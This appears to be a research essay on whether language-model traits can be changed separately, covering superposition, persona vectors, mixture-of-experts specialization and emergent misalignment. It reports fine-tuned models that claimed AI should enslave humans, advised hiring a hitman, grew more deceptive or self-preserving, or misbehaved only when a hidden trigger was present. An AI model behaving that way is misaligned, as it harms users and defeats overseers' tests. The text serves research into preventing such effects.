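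Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other while the network runs, but rarity prevents much less interference during training. If a unit responds to the hidden state $h$ with $w\cdot h$, a gradient step on a text where only feature 1 is active changes $w$ by a multiple of $W_1$. The unit's response to feature 2 then changes by the same multiple of $W_1\cdot W_2$, even if the two features never occur in the same text. For this unit, the overlap $W_1\cdot W_2$ plays the role of the tangent kernel in the first-order formula for cross-effects.

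### How small the overlaps can be

A result called the Welch bound limits how nearly perpendicular a large set of directions can be. Any $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, must include a pair whose overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}.$$

To see why, we can put all the overlaps into an $n \times n$ matrix with ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/d$. The squares of all the matrix's entries have the same sum. Subtracting $n$ for the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ other entries gives an average squared overlap of at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$, so the largest squared overlap is at least this big too.

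For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015. Randomly chosen directions would typically overlap by only slightly more than the bound, $1/\sqrt{4096}$ or about 0.016, although the worst of their 839 million pairs would overlap by nearly 0.1. Interference between a typical pair of features can therefore be slight, even with ten times as many features as dimensions.

The bound is a minimum, and overlaps between trained features can be larger. Even in the regular pentagon, the largest overlap is 0.81, whereas the bound for five vectors in two dimensions is 0.61. Small overlaps can also add up. If fine-tuning shifts a thousand features by one unit each, and each overlaps with a trait's direction by 0.015, the trait's reading moves by about 0.5 when the signs are random and by 15 when they are all the same. The correction that worked for two directions also fails when the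 features span the whole space, because no direction is perpendicular to all of them. A developer can use it to protect a short list of traits, but not everything the network represents.

A single typical overlap between feature directions is therefore unlikely to produce a strong link between two traits. A strong link suggests that the traits share a feature or that the effects of many small overlaps add up, unless training has left the two feature directions much closer than necessary.

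### Whether experts reduce superposition

If each expert had to store only a few features, it might not need superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by dividing the toy model into experts. An undivided network with six dimensions stored 10 of 20 features. Three experts with two dimensions each, with only one expert running on each input, stored 8. Dividing the network meant that only features in the same expert could interfere with each other. In a larger comparison with 100 features, the number of features per dimension fell as the same total capacity was divided among more experts.

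The networks divided into experts reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the undivided network at every level of sparsity, and they separated features only partly. Of 1,000 experts in networks with ordinary random starting weights, 461 stored no feature free of superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that results from toy networks with synthetic data may not transfer to transformers. An especially relevant difference is that each toy expert compresses the input into its own vector and reconstructs it from that vector alone, whereas experts in a transformer share the residual stream. Features that are separate inside two experts can therefore still overlap there.

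In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well a classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of program code, from a handful of neurons. They compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts (MoE) and some ordinary. In the MoE models, one neuron was often nearly enough, while the ordinary models usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, outscored an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

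The comparison may favor the MoEs somewhat. For each concept, the study used the best layer of an ordinary model but the best single expert in an MoE, which gives the MoE more candidates. It also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent there. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that MoEs eliminate superposition, and they allow that it may also exist between experts.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what experts add to the residual stream. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is an estimate of one feature. Because the layer sums its experts' weighted outputs, expert $j$ contributes exactly $g_j\,(w\cdot u_j)$ to a feature, where $g_j$ is the router's weight for that expert, $u_j$ is the expert's output and $w$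 is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature.

In three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, between 57 and 62 percent of about a million features had exactly one expert with an average share of 20 percent or more. Roughly four in ten pairs of experts had no feature for which both reached that threshold. Some experts had recognizable subjects. A language model classified 87 percent of a sample of one expert's features as concerning Java programming, compared with 2 percent of features from the other experts. These results cover a single model. Zhuo and colleagues also note that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the output imperfectly and can split one feature into several or merge one into another.

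An expert with features of its own can still combine unrelated ones. One of Qwen's experts, for example, was labeled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that such mixtures are typical. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One cluster is a strict standard, because a coherent subject such as programming could well span several clusters this fine, but the averages are still closer to random assignment than to one cluster.

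Lasy and colleagues explain the mixtures by analogy with superposition among neurons. They argue that one expert can handle both fitness and algorithms with little interference because the two subjects seldom come up together. They add that load balancing spreads the tokens of one subject over many experts when a training batch covers few subjects. Fine-tuning an expert that handles both subjects on algorithms could change how it handles fitness questions, unless the two use different neurons or nearly perpendicular directions inside it. None of these studies fine-tuned an expert to test this.

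Traits may not be separate even if each expert has one clear job. Zhuo and colleagues measured which expert writes a feature, but not which behaviors depend on it. Flattery, politeness and reluctance to criticize code could all depend on the feature "the user is hoping for praise". If cleaner specialization meant that a single expert wrote this feature, all three traits would then depend on that expert.

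### Persona vectors

Research on persona vectors looks for directions that correspond to whole traits. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it as follows. The researcher prompts a model in two ways, once to bring out a trait and once to suppress it. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher keeps the answers that pass on both. For each group, the researcher then averages the residual stream at one layer over the generated tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

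$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior from successive stages in the training of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, though humor remained weak throughout. Vectors from early stages still steered the finished chat model. Fine-tuning the finished model can therefore change a trait by shifting activity along one of these existing directions instead of building the behavior anew.

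According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Other researchers have found similar directions in models with emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* also explains why fine-tuning might act this way. Some forms of fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream, and if that vector points along $v$, it has the same effect as steering along $v$ on every input. All traits that depend on $v$ would then shift, including those the training examples didn't involve.

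The vectors for different traits are not perpendicular. *PERSONA* (2026) finds the expected strongly negative overlaps between opposite traits, but also some correlations between traits that are supposed to be separate dimensions of personality. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also reports correlations, for example between agreeableness and openness. In that paper, forcing all the trait directions to be perpendicular reduced the dependence between traits but made steering much less effective. Slight interference would not explain such a large loss, since removing an overlap of 0.2 reduces the effect by only 4 percent. The paper concludes that some traits rely on shared structure that the model needs for coherent text. Steering may also have weakened because the perpendicular directions pushed the hidden state outside its usual range.

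### Which traits move together

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, provide the broadest measurements of coupled traits. They strengthened each of 24 traits in turn and scored the model on all the others. To strengthen a trait, they used instructions in the prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They tested three models, though not every method suited every model. In the 237 runs that successfully shifted the target trait, the other traits shifted about a quarter as far on average.

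Some of the links between traits were unwelcome. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised both punitiveness and compliance with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for deontological (duty-based) ethics raised self-preservation. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variance.

Several results favor common causes over accidental overlaps. The side effects of fine-tuning in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the other models, whereas overlaps that arose by chance as each network packed its features should differ between networks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three models are versions of the same model, and all three had the same demonstrations and the same judge. Hunter and colleagues did, however, remove test questions that measured more than one trait. Side effects of instructions in the prompt, which change no weights, also correlated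 at 0.58 with those of fine-tuning, so at least some of the coupling was probably present before fine-tuning.

The side effects of fine-tuning were often one-sided, too. The effect of training trait A on trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of training B on A, although the correlation was 0.56 for reinforcement learning. An overlap between two directions of equal length would give the same cross-effect both ways, because the dot product does not depend on order, but a shared feature can give unequal cross-effects. Suppose that A equals the strength of feature $f$, and B equals $f$ plus a feature of its own. Raising A by one unit through $f$ raises B by one unit. Raising B by one unit with gradient steps raises each of its two features by half a unit, so A rises by only half a unit.

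Some of the movement followed the same pattern whichever trait Hunter and colleagues strengthened. They call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model toward its base version, from before instruction training. Two traits can therefore move together because both respond to fine-tuning in general, and researchers who train only one trait cannot distinguish this from a specific link between the two.

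### Whether the directions are causes

A direction that predicts a trait need not cause it, as with the motion and color directions in Saha and colleagues' networks. The same could be true of a persona vector, because it contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of answers. Answers written to sound evil may also be shorter or blunter, or contain more refusals, and $v$ could include any of these differences.

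Steering partly answers this objection because it tests whether changing the direction changes the behavior. Moskvoretskii and colleagues increased traits by adding the vectors, and used random and shuffled vectors as controls. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering against a trait in unmodified models reduced its expression from initial levels of 4 to 34 percent to below 6 percent. The text stayed coherent except when steering suppressed hallucination in a Llama model.

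These experiments show that a vector contains something that can move the trait, but not that the whole vector is the cause. In OLMo-3, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. An early vector could therefore steer the model with only about 9 percent of its squared length along the final direction. The rest of the vector might do nothing, or it might move other traits. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), two standard methods were used to extract directions for the same kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with one direction reduced a second kind of hallucination, while steering with the other made it worse. A side effect of steering may therefore come from the extraction method rather than from a feature that the two traits share.

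Steering an existing model also doesn't show whether fine-tuning acts through the same direction. Preventative steering comes closer to testing this. The developer adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning, to reduce how far training shifts the weights in that direction, and removes it afterwards. If fine-tuning produced the trait only through this direction, a strong enough vector should prevent it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* found that fine-tuning alone raised trait expression to between 89 and 100 percent, and that preventative steering only partially suppressed it. Fine-tuning may have also acted through other directions, or the steering may have been too weak or in the wrong layer. The experiments cannot rule out the latter because they used single runs over a coarse range of strengths. Preventative steering also changed how the models refused harmful requests.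 Safety scores mostly improved, but not when the target was sycophancy in Llama.

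## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

According to premise 4, training a trait changes only the group of weights that produces it. Fine-tuning on one narrow task is a good test of this premise because researchers know what the examples teach and can measure what else has changed. The best-known counterexample is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful or deceptive after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

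### Insecure code and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, first published in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new programming requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, whereas the original model gave none. When fine-tuned, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time. Fine-tuned models asserted that AI should enslave humans, for example, and advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

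The 20 percent figure comes from only eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers selected these questions afterwards because they brought out interesting behavior, and that the rate on the study's 48 pre-registered questions was 6 percent. So 20 percent is a poor estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, though the contrast with the original model's zero remains.

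Betley and colleagues ran three controls. They fine-tuned one set of models on secure code and a second on examples of compliance with harmful requests ("jailbreak" fine-tuning). For the third, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance to teach a class about them. None of the controls produced similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that whether misalignment spreads depends on the intent that the examples imply, not only on the content of the answers.

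The teaching control is the most relevant one for the argument about separate parts. Both runs started from the same model and trained it to produce the same flawed code. Any boundaries between groups of weights were therefore the same in both and can't explain why misalignment spread in one run and not the other. The comparison doesn't hold everything else fixed, though. A model that has been asked for insecure code may already be inclined to write it, so the examples would produce smaller errors and move the weights less. The two runs also teach slightly different behaviors, since supplying a flaw on request is different from adding one without telling the user.

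Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as a remedy. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, so the examples no longer imply that the model misbehaves unasked. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 percent to about 3 percent, but they add that targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Betley and colleagues likewise produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A low score on ordinary questions can therefore mean that the trait has become conditional, and tests will miss it unless their questions include the condition.

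Implied intent probably doesn't fully explain the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real forum answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even training on the most upvoted ones caused some.

The jailbreak control gives some support to the view that traits can be separate. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models given jailbreak fine-tuning complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, the model still refused 98.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.0 percent for a version trained on secure code. Complying with harmful requests and volunteering harmful answers therefore come close to meeting Sternberg's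 criterion of separate modifiability. The researchers did not assign either trait to its own group of weights.

### How few weights are enough

In most of these experiments, training could change weights throughout the network, so it is no surprise that premise 4 failed. Experiments with very small adapters are more informative. The rank of a LoRA adapter is the width of the two thin matrices whose product it adds to a frozen weight matrix $W$. At rank 1, each is a single vector, and the layer's output on a hidden state $h$ becomes

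$$W'h = Wh + s\,(a\cdot h)\,b,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. Training can change only the two vectors, $a$ and $b$. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that is 10,000 numbers in place of 25 million, or less than one in a million of the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model.

Betley and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Turner, Soligo and others produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result while testing how robust the phenomenon is. They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance.

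The formula helps explain how such a small change can affect many behaviors. The adapter always pushes the layer's output along the same direction, $b$, and only the size of the push depends on the input. Suppose that $a\cdot h$ is 1 on a typical question about investments and 0.8 on a question about a marriage. The push on the marriage question is then 80 percent as large. If later layers respond to $b$ by making the answer more reckless, they will do so for both questions. To confine the change to finance, training would have to find a vector $a$ whose product with $h$ is large for financial questions and close to zero for others. When every training example is about finance, a vector that also gives large products for other questions does not increase the prediction error.

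These results clearly show that modifying a single weight matrix can change behaviors other than the one being trained. A developer could define the group of weights for financial advice as the one matrix that the adapter modifies, which would make premise 4 true by definition. The other behaviors would still change, because they also depend on that matrix.

The adapter's ten thousand parameters are very unlikely to encode a new set of harmful answers on every subject. More plausibly, the adapter makes the model use something it has already learned. The early appearance of persona vectors in pre-training is consistent with this. So is Betley and colleagues' finding that a base model, which has had only pre-training, also became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. The effect therefore does not require the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The exact rates of misalignment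 are hard to interpret because the base model answered every question with code, and a harmful answer in code is difficult to distinguish from the insecure code it was trained to write.

### Whether different fine-tunes share a mechanism

If narrow training works by strengthening something already in the model, models fine-tuned on different subjects should change in similar ways internally. A second 2025 study by Soligo, Turner and others found this in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. They extracted a direction from each model by comparing misaligned with aligned answers, much as for a persona vector. Cosine similarities between the directions were mostly above 0.8, and removing the direction reduced misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers, using sparse autoencoders the same year, found that training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a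 "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on inputs unrelated to code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that the common direction is less general than these results suggest. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but only −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment. So at least two internal changes can lead to what a judge would call broad misalignment, and suppressing one may not suppress the other.

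Li and colleagues also rewrote the medical examples as code, for instance as functions that return the same bad advice. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from the original and rewritten examples had a similarity of only 0.46. Part of what earlier work identified as a general misalignment direction may therefore reflect the conversational format its training sets shared.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved a later hidden state toward the direction of misalignment. They ranked all 368 heads below the measured layer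 by this effect. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Three random sets of five heads would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

A random draw is too easy a standard, because some heads have large effects on that layer whatever the training data. Haseeb and Tahir's intervention is stronger evidence. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those the original model would have produced. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

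| Training data | Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The researchers also transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, this restored between 59 and 119 percent of those heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so one model's heads can partly replace another's.

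These results come from nine prompts, one small model and one training run per subject. Fine-tuning may have made its decisive changes upstream of the heads, because a head's output reflects everything before it. Haseeb and Tahir did not check whether the finance model still gave risky financial advice after the replacement. If it stopped, the heads would be a common path for the narrow and the broad behavior. If it continued, a developer might be able to block the broad behavior at those heads and keep the narrow one.

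### Whether a narrow solution exists

Many settings of the weights could fit the same training examples, and some of them might leave other behaviors unchanged. If ordinary training tends to reach settings that also change other behaviors, the broad effects may be due to the training procedure rather than a strict limit of the network. A 2026 study led by Soligo supports this. Zhang and colleagues summarize it as finding that general misalignment is a much easier solution to reach than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability.

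Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate to push the model out of the solution it was settling into. Then they looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

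The search covered one dataset and varied only the schedule, so it doesn't rule out a narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same region. Other models learn narrow solutions without special measures.

### Models that stay narrow

Schreiber and Goldstein made the most systematic replication attempt. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds for each, and measured misalignment with 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in score between the two versions of each model. A positive number means the insecure-code version was more misaligned, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant increase.

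| Model | Type | Total parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MoE | 671B | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | MoE | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MoE | 120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | dense | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | dense | 70B | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | MoE | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00* |
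| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MoE | 30B | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoE | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | dense | 8B | +0.07 | no data |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | dense | 8B | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | dense | 4B | −0.28 | +0.28 |

After narrow fine-tuning on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed. Such fine-tuning therefore often has no detectable broad effect.

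Both consistently affected models are mixtures of experts, so dividing the feed-forward layers into experts does not prevent emergent misalignment. We can't tell from these results whether it makes emergent misalignment more or less likely, because no dense model in the study has more than 70 billion parameters and both affected models have more than 200 billion. Models closer in size differ in other ways. GPT-OSS-120B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, for example, come from different companies and were trained differently. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier finding that mixtures of experts are less vulnerable than dense models at small scale, and infer from their own two large ones that size matters more than architecture. That inference is weak because they did not test a dense model of similar size.

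A clean comparison would need a dense model and a mixture of experts with the same training data and a comparable number of parameters, and none of the studies here includes such a pair. A mixture can match a dense model in total parameters or in parameters used per token, but usually not in both. The experiment also trained adapters on all the attention and feed-forward layers, so the results don't show what happens when a developer trains one expert and freezes the others.

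Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the average increase in misalignment. The correlation depends heavily on the few largest models and includes GPT-4o, whose size was estimated by people outside OpenAI.

### Early stopping

In the same study, Schreiber and Goldstein examined when misalignment appears during training. They saved a checkpoint about every five steps and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code version was not significantly more misaligned than the secure-code version. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed, this was step 8 of about 40, when the model had made 93 percent of its eventual progress at writing insecure code. The average across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared was also 93 percent. Stopping at this checkpoint kept at least 90 percent of the progress in five of the seven runs, but only 75 percent in one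 of the Qwen3-235B runs.

This is the best evidence that a developer can train one trait and leave the others nearly unchanged without redesigning the network. It also bears on the first-order formula, under which each small training step changes both behaviors in a fixed ratio. If that ratio had stayed constant, a model that had made 93 percent of its progress on the task would also have had most of its eventual misalignment. Either the ratio rose sharply later in training, or the measure of progress reached its ceiling while the weights kept changing. Betley and colleagues' measurements suggest that the misalignment really did come later. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct trained on secure and insecure code differed in their coding before about step 40, but the probabilities they gave to misaligned answers diverged only after that.

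Betley and colleagues nevertheless doubted that early stopping would be a solution, because the model kept getting better at the task after misalignment had begun to grow. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that stopping early usually loses little of that improvement. But they call a checkpoint safe when they find no significant difference in misalignment, and a checkpoint with a small increase could easily meet that standard. On prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code version, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

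Stopping early was less effective when the training task was closer to the traits under test. All twelve models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became more misaligned on the sentence test. This happened on average after 39 percent of their progress on the task, and no early checkpoint avoided it while keeping 90 percent of the progress. Because the test includes questions about human safety, part of the increase may be the trained behavior itself. Truthfulness declined in only seven of the twelve models, usually late in training.

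For GPT-4o, whose training checkpoints are not available to customers, Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. They did not train for longer to compensate, so the lower rate probably worked much like stopping early.

### Response length

Rao and colleagues' doubts mainly concern recovery from misalignment. After fine-tuning their model on risky financial advice, they trained it on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky answers again. At first, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and keep it aligned through the second round of risky advice.

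The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to a similar length, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found that an abrupt turn in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently accompany changes in behavior.

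The initial misalignment appeared with both small and large adapters, and these results don't undermine that finding. They do show that an accidental property of the training data can greatly change a measured cross-effect. Studies that compare good and bad examples need to match them for length and format as well as subject, or they may attribute an effect of answer length to the model's values.

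### Different kinds of misalignment

A single misalignment rate can also hide which traits changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hallucination. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behavior, they divided the increase by the largest increase possible:

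$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b},$$

where $r_b$ and $r'_b$ are the rates of the behavior before and after fine-tuning. If a model is deceptive on 60 percent of the questions before and 80 percent after, $\Delta_b$ is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$.

The behaviors did not all increase equally. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, all eight increased in Ministral-3-14B, by 0.18 to 0.73. In Gemma-4-31B, deception increased by 0.43, but every other behavior increased by less than 0.07. Domingues and colleagues also found that among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the original questions but had become more discriminatory. The original test can therefore miss cross-effects entirely, and it can also make a change in one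 or two traits look like a general change of character.

Capability loss is another possible confounder. Ministral-3-14B had the largest overall increase, but it also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. A model that knows less will hallucinate more, regardless of any change in its other traits.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, with an average increase of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may be because of where the adapters were placed. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use standard attention. The other 48 mix information between tokens in a different way, and the adapters did not modify that part. If this explanation is right, the choice of which weights to train can strongly limit how far misalignment spreads. But they did not test it by adapting the remaining parts, and the model may be resistant for another reason, such as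 its earlier training.

Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible if size matters only in models larger than that.

### Generalization from data or coupling between parts

One could object that this has little to do with the parts of a network, because models are supposed to generalize. A model trained on thousands of examples of an assistant giving harmful answers may simply learn that the assistant is harmful, and any good learner might do the same, however its weights were arranged.

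Li and colleagues make the best case for this view. They averaged the model's hidden states on the training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, so prompts that resembled the training data tended to get more misaligned answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. They chose the layer with the best result and plotted averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance would probably predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

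Betley and colleagues found that format had a similar effect. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-4o on these sequences without the instructions to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Li and colleagues instead changed the format of the training examples, which reduced misalignment by about half on average. Resemblance to the test questions can't fully explain their result, because misalignment fell when they turned advice into code and also when they turned code into advice.

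These results show that the data matter a great deal, but the effect still requires coupling. The fine-tuned model differs from the original only in the weights that training changed. If its answers to questions about marriage are different, they must depend on some of those weights, because otherwise no training data could produce the effect. Coupling is how the change reaches the inputs it generalizes to.

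The first-order formula depends on both the training data and the network. The training examples determine the error signal and the inputs, and the network determines how sensitive its outputs on other inputs are to the same weights. Distance between hidden states also depends on both. In the rank-1 example, a prompt whose hidden state is close to those of the training prompts will usually have a similar value of $a\cdot h$, so the update shifts it by a similar amount. We would therefore expect a correlation with distance if all the behaviors ran through a single shared direction.

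Researchers can separately test how much the spread depends on the examples and how much it depends on a particular path inside the network. To test the first, they keep the model fixed and change the examples, as in the teaching control. To test the second, they would keep the examples fixed, block a suspected path during training, and check whether the model still learns the narrow task. If the broad effects disappear and the narrow skill remains, the spread depended on that path. If both remain, the path was not essential. If both disappear, the narrow and broad behaviors may share a cause, in which case blocking the path can't separate them.

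Concept ablation fine-tuning comes close to this experiment by removing selected directions from the hidden states while the model trains on the narrow task. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models and balanced alignment and task performance better than early stopping did. Much of the spread in those models thus seems to have depended on directions that researchers could find and block. The researchers found these directions by interpreting features in the hidden states, and the method does not require those features to belong to any one group of weights.

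## Correlated response when whole models are selected

Premise 4 also covers selection among whole models, such as keeping the version that flatters users least. The developer keeps or discards all of a model's weights together, so they can't confine selection to one module by freezing the rest. Early stopping is also a form of selection, in which the candidates are checkpoints from a single run.

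Selection acts only on measured behavior, so if the versions of a model that flatter least also tend to write worse code, selecting for less flattery will lower coding skill, whatever the reason for the association. Breeders call this change in an unselected trait, caused by selection on another, a correlated response. Its size depends on how the traits vary together across the candidates.

### Lande's equation

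The standard formula for correlated responses comes from the geneticist Russell Lande, who published it in 1979:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta.$$

Here $\Delta\bar z$ lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next. The matrix $G$ has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere. The selection gradient $\beta$ measures, for each trait, how steeply a candidate's chance of survival, relative to the average, rises with that trait while the other traits stay the same. The equation assumes the traits are roughly normally distributed.

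Let trait 1 be resistance to flattery and trait 2 be skill at code. Each has a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.6, and the developer selects on trait 1 alone with a strength of 0.5. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Coding skill rises by 0.3 standard deviations, although the developer never tested it. A selection strength of 0.5 corresponds to keeping about the best 70 percent of a large group. If the developer instead keeps only the best of ten models, that model is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in resistance to flattery and 0.92 above it in coding skill.

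The developer can prevent the side effect by selecting on both traits. A gradient of $(0.5, -0.3)$ gives responses of 0.32 and 0, so coding skill does not change and the gain in trait 1 shrinks by 36 percent. That fraction is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 1 would leave no gain. Similarly, removing an overlap of $c$ between two feature directions reduces the intended effect by a fraction $c^2$.

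### What passes to successors

Lande's equation describes the next generation, so $G$ includes only the variation that parents pass on. For models, the response lasts only if the kept models' traits pass to their successors through copied weights, training data or recipes (the code and settings of a training run). Suppose one version flatters less because of a lucky random seed. A successor that continues training from its weights starts with the same advantage, but a model trained from scratch with a different seed does not inherit the advantage or any correlated change in coding skill.

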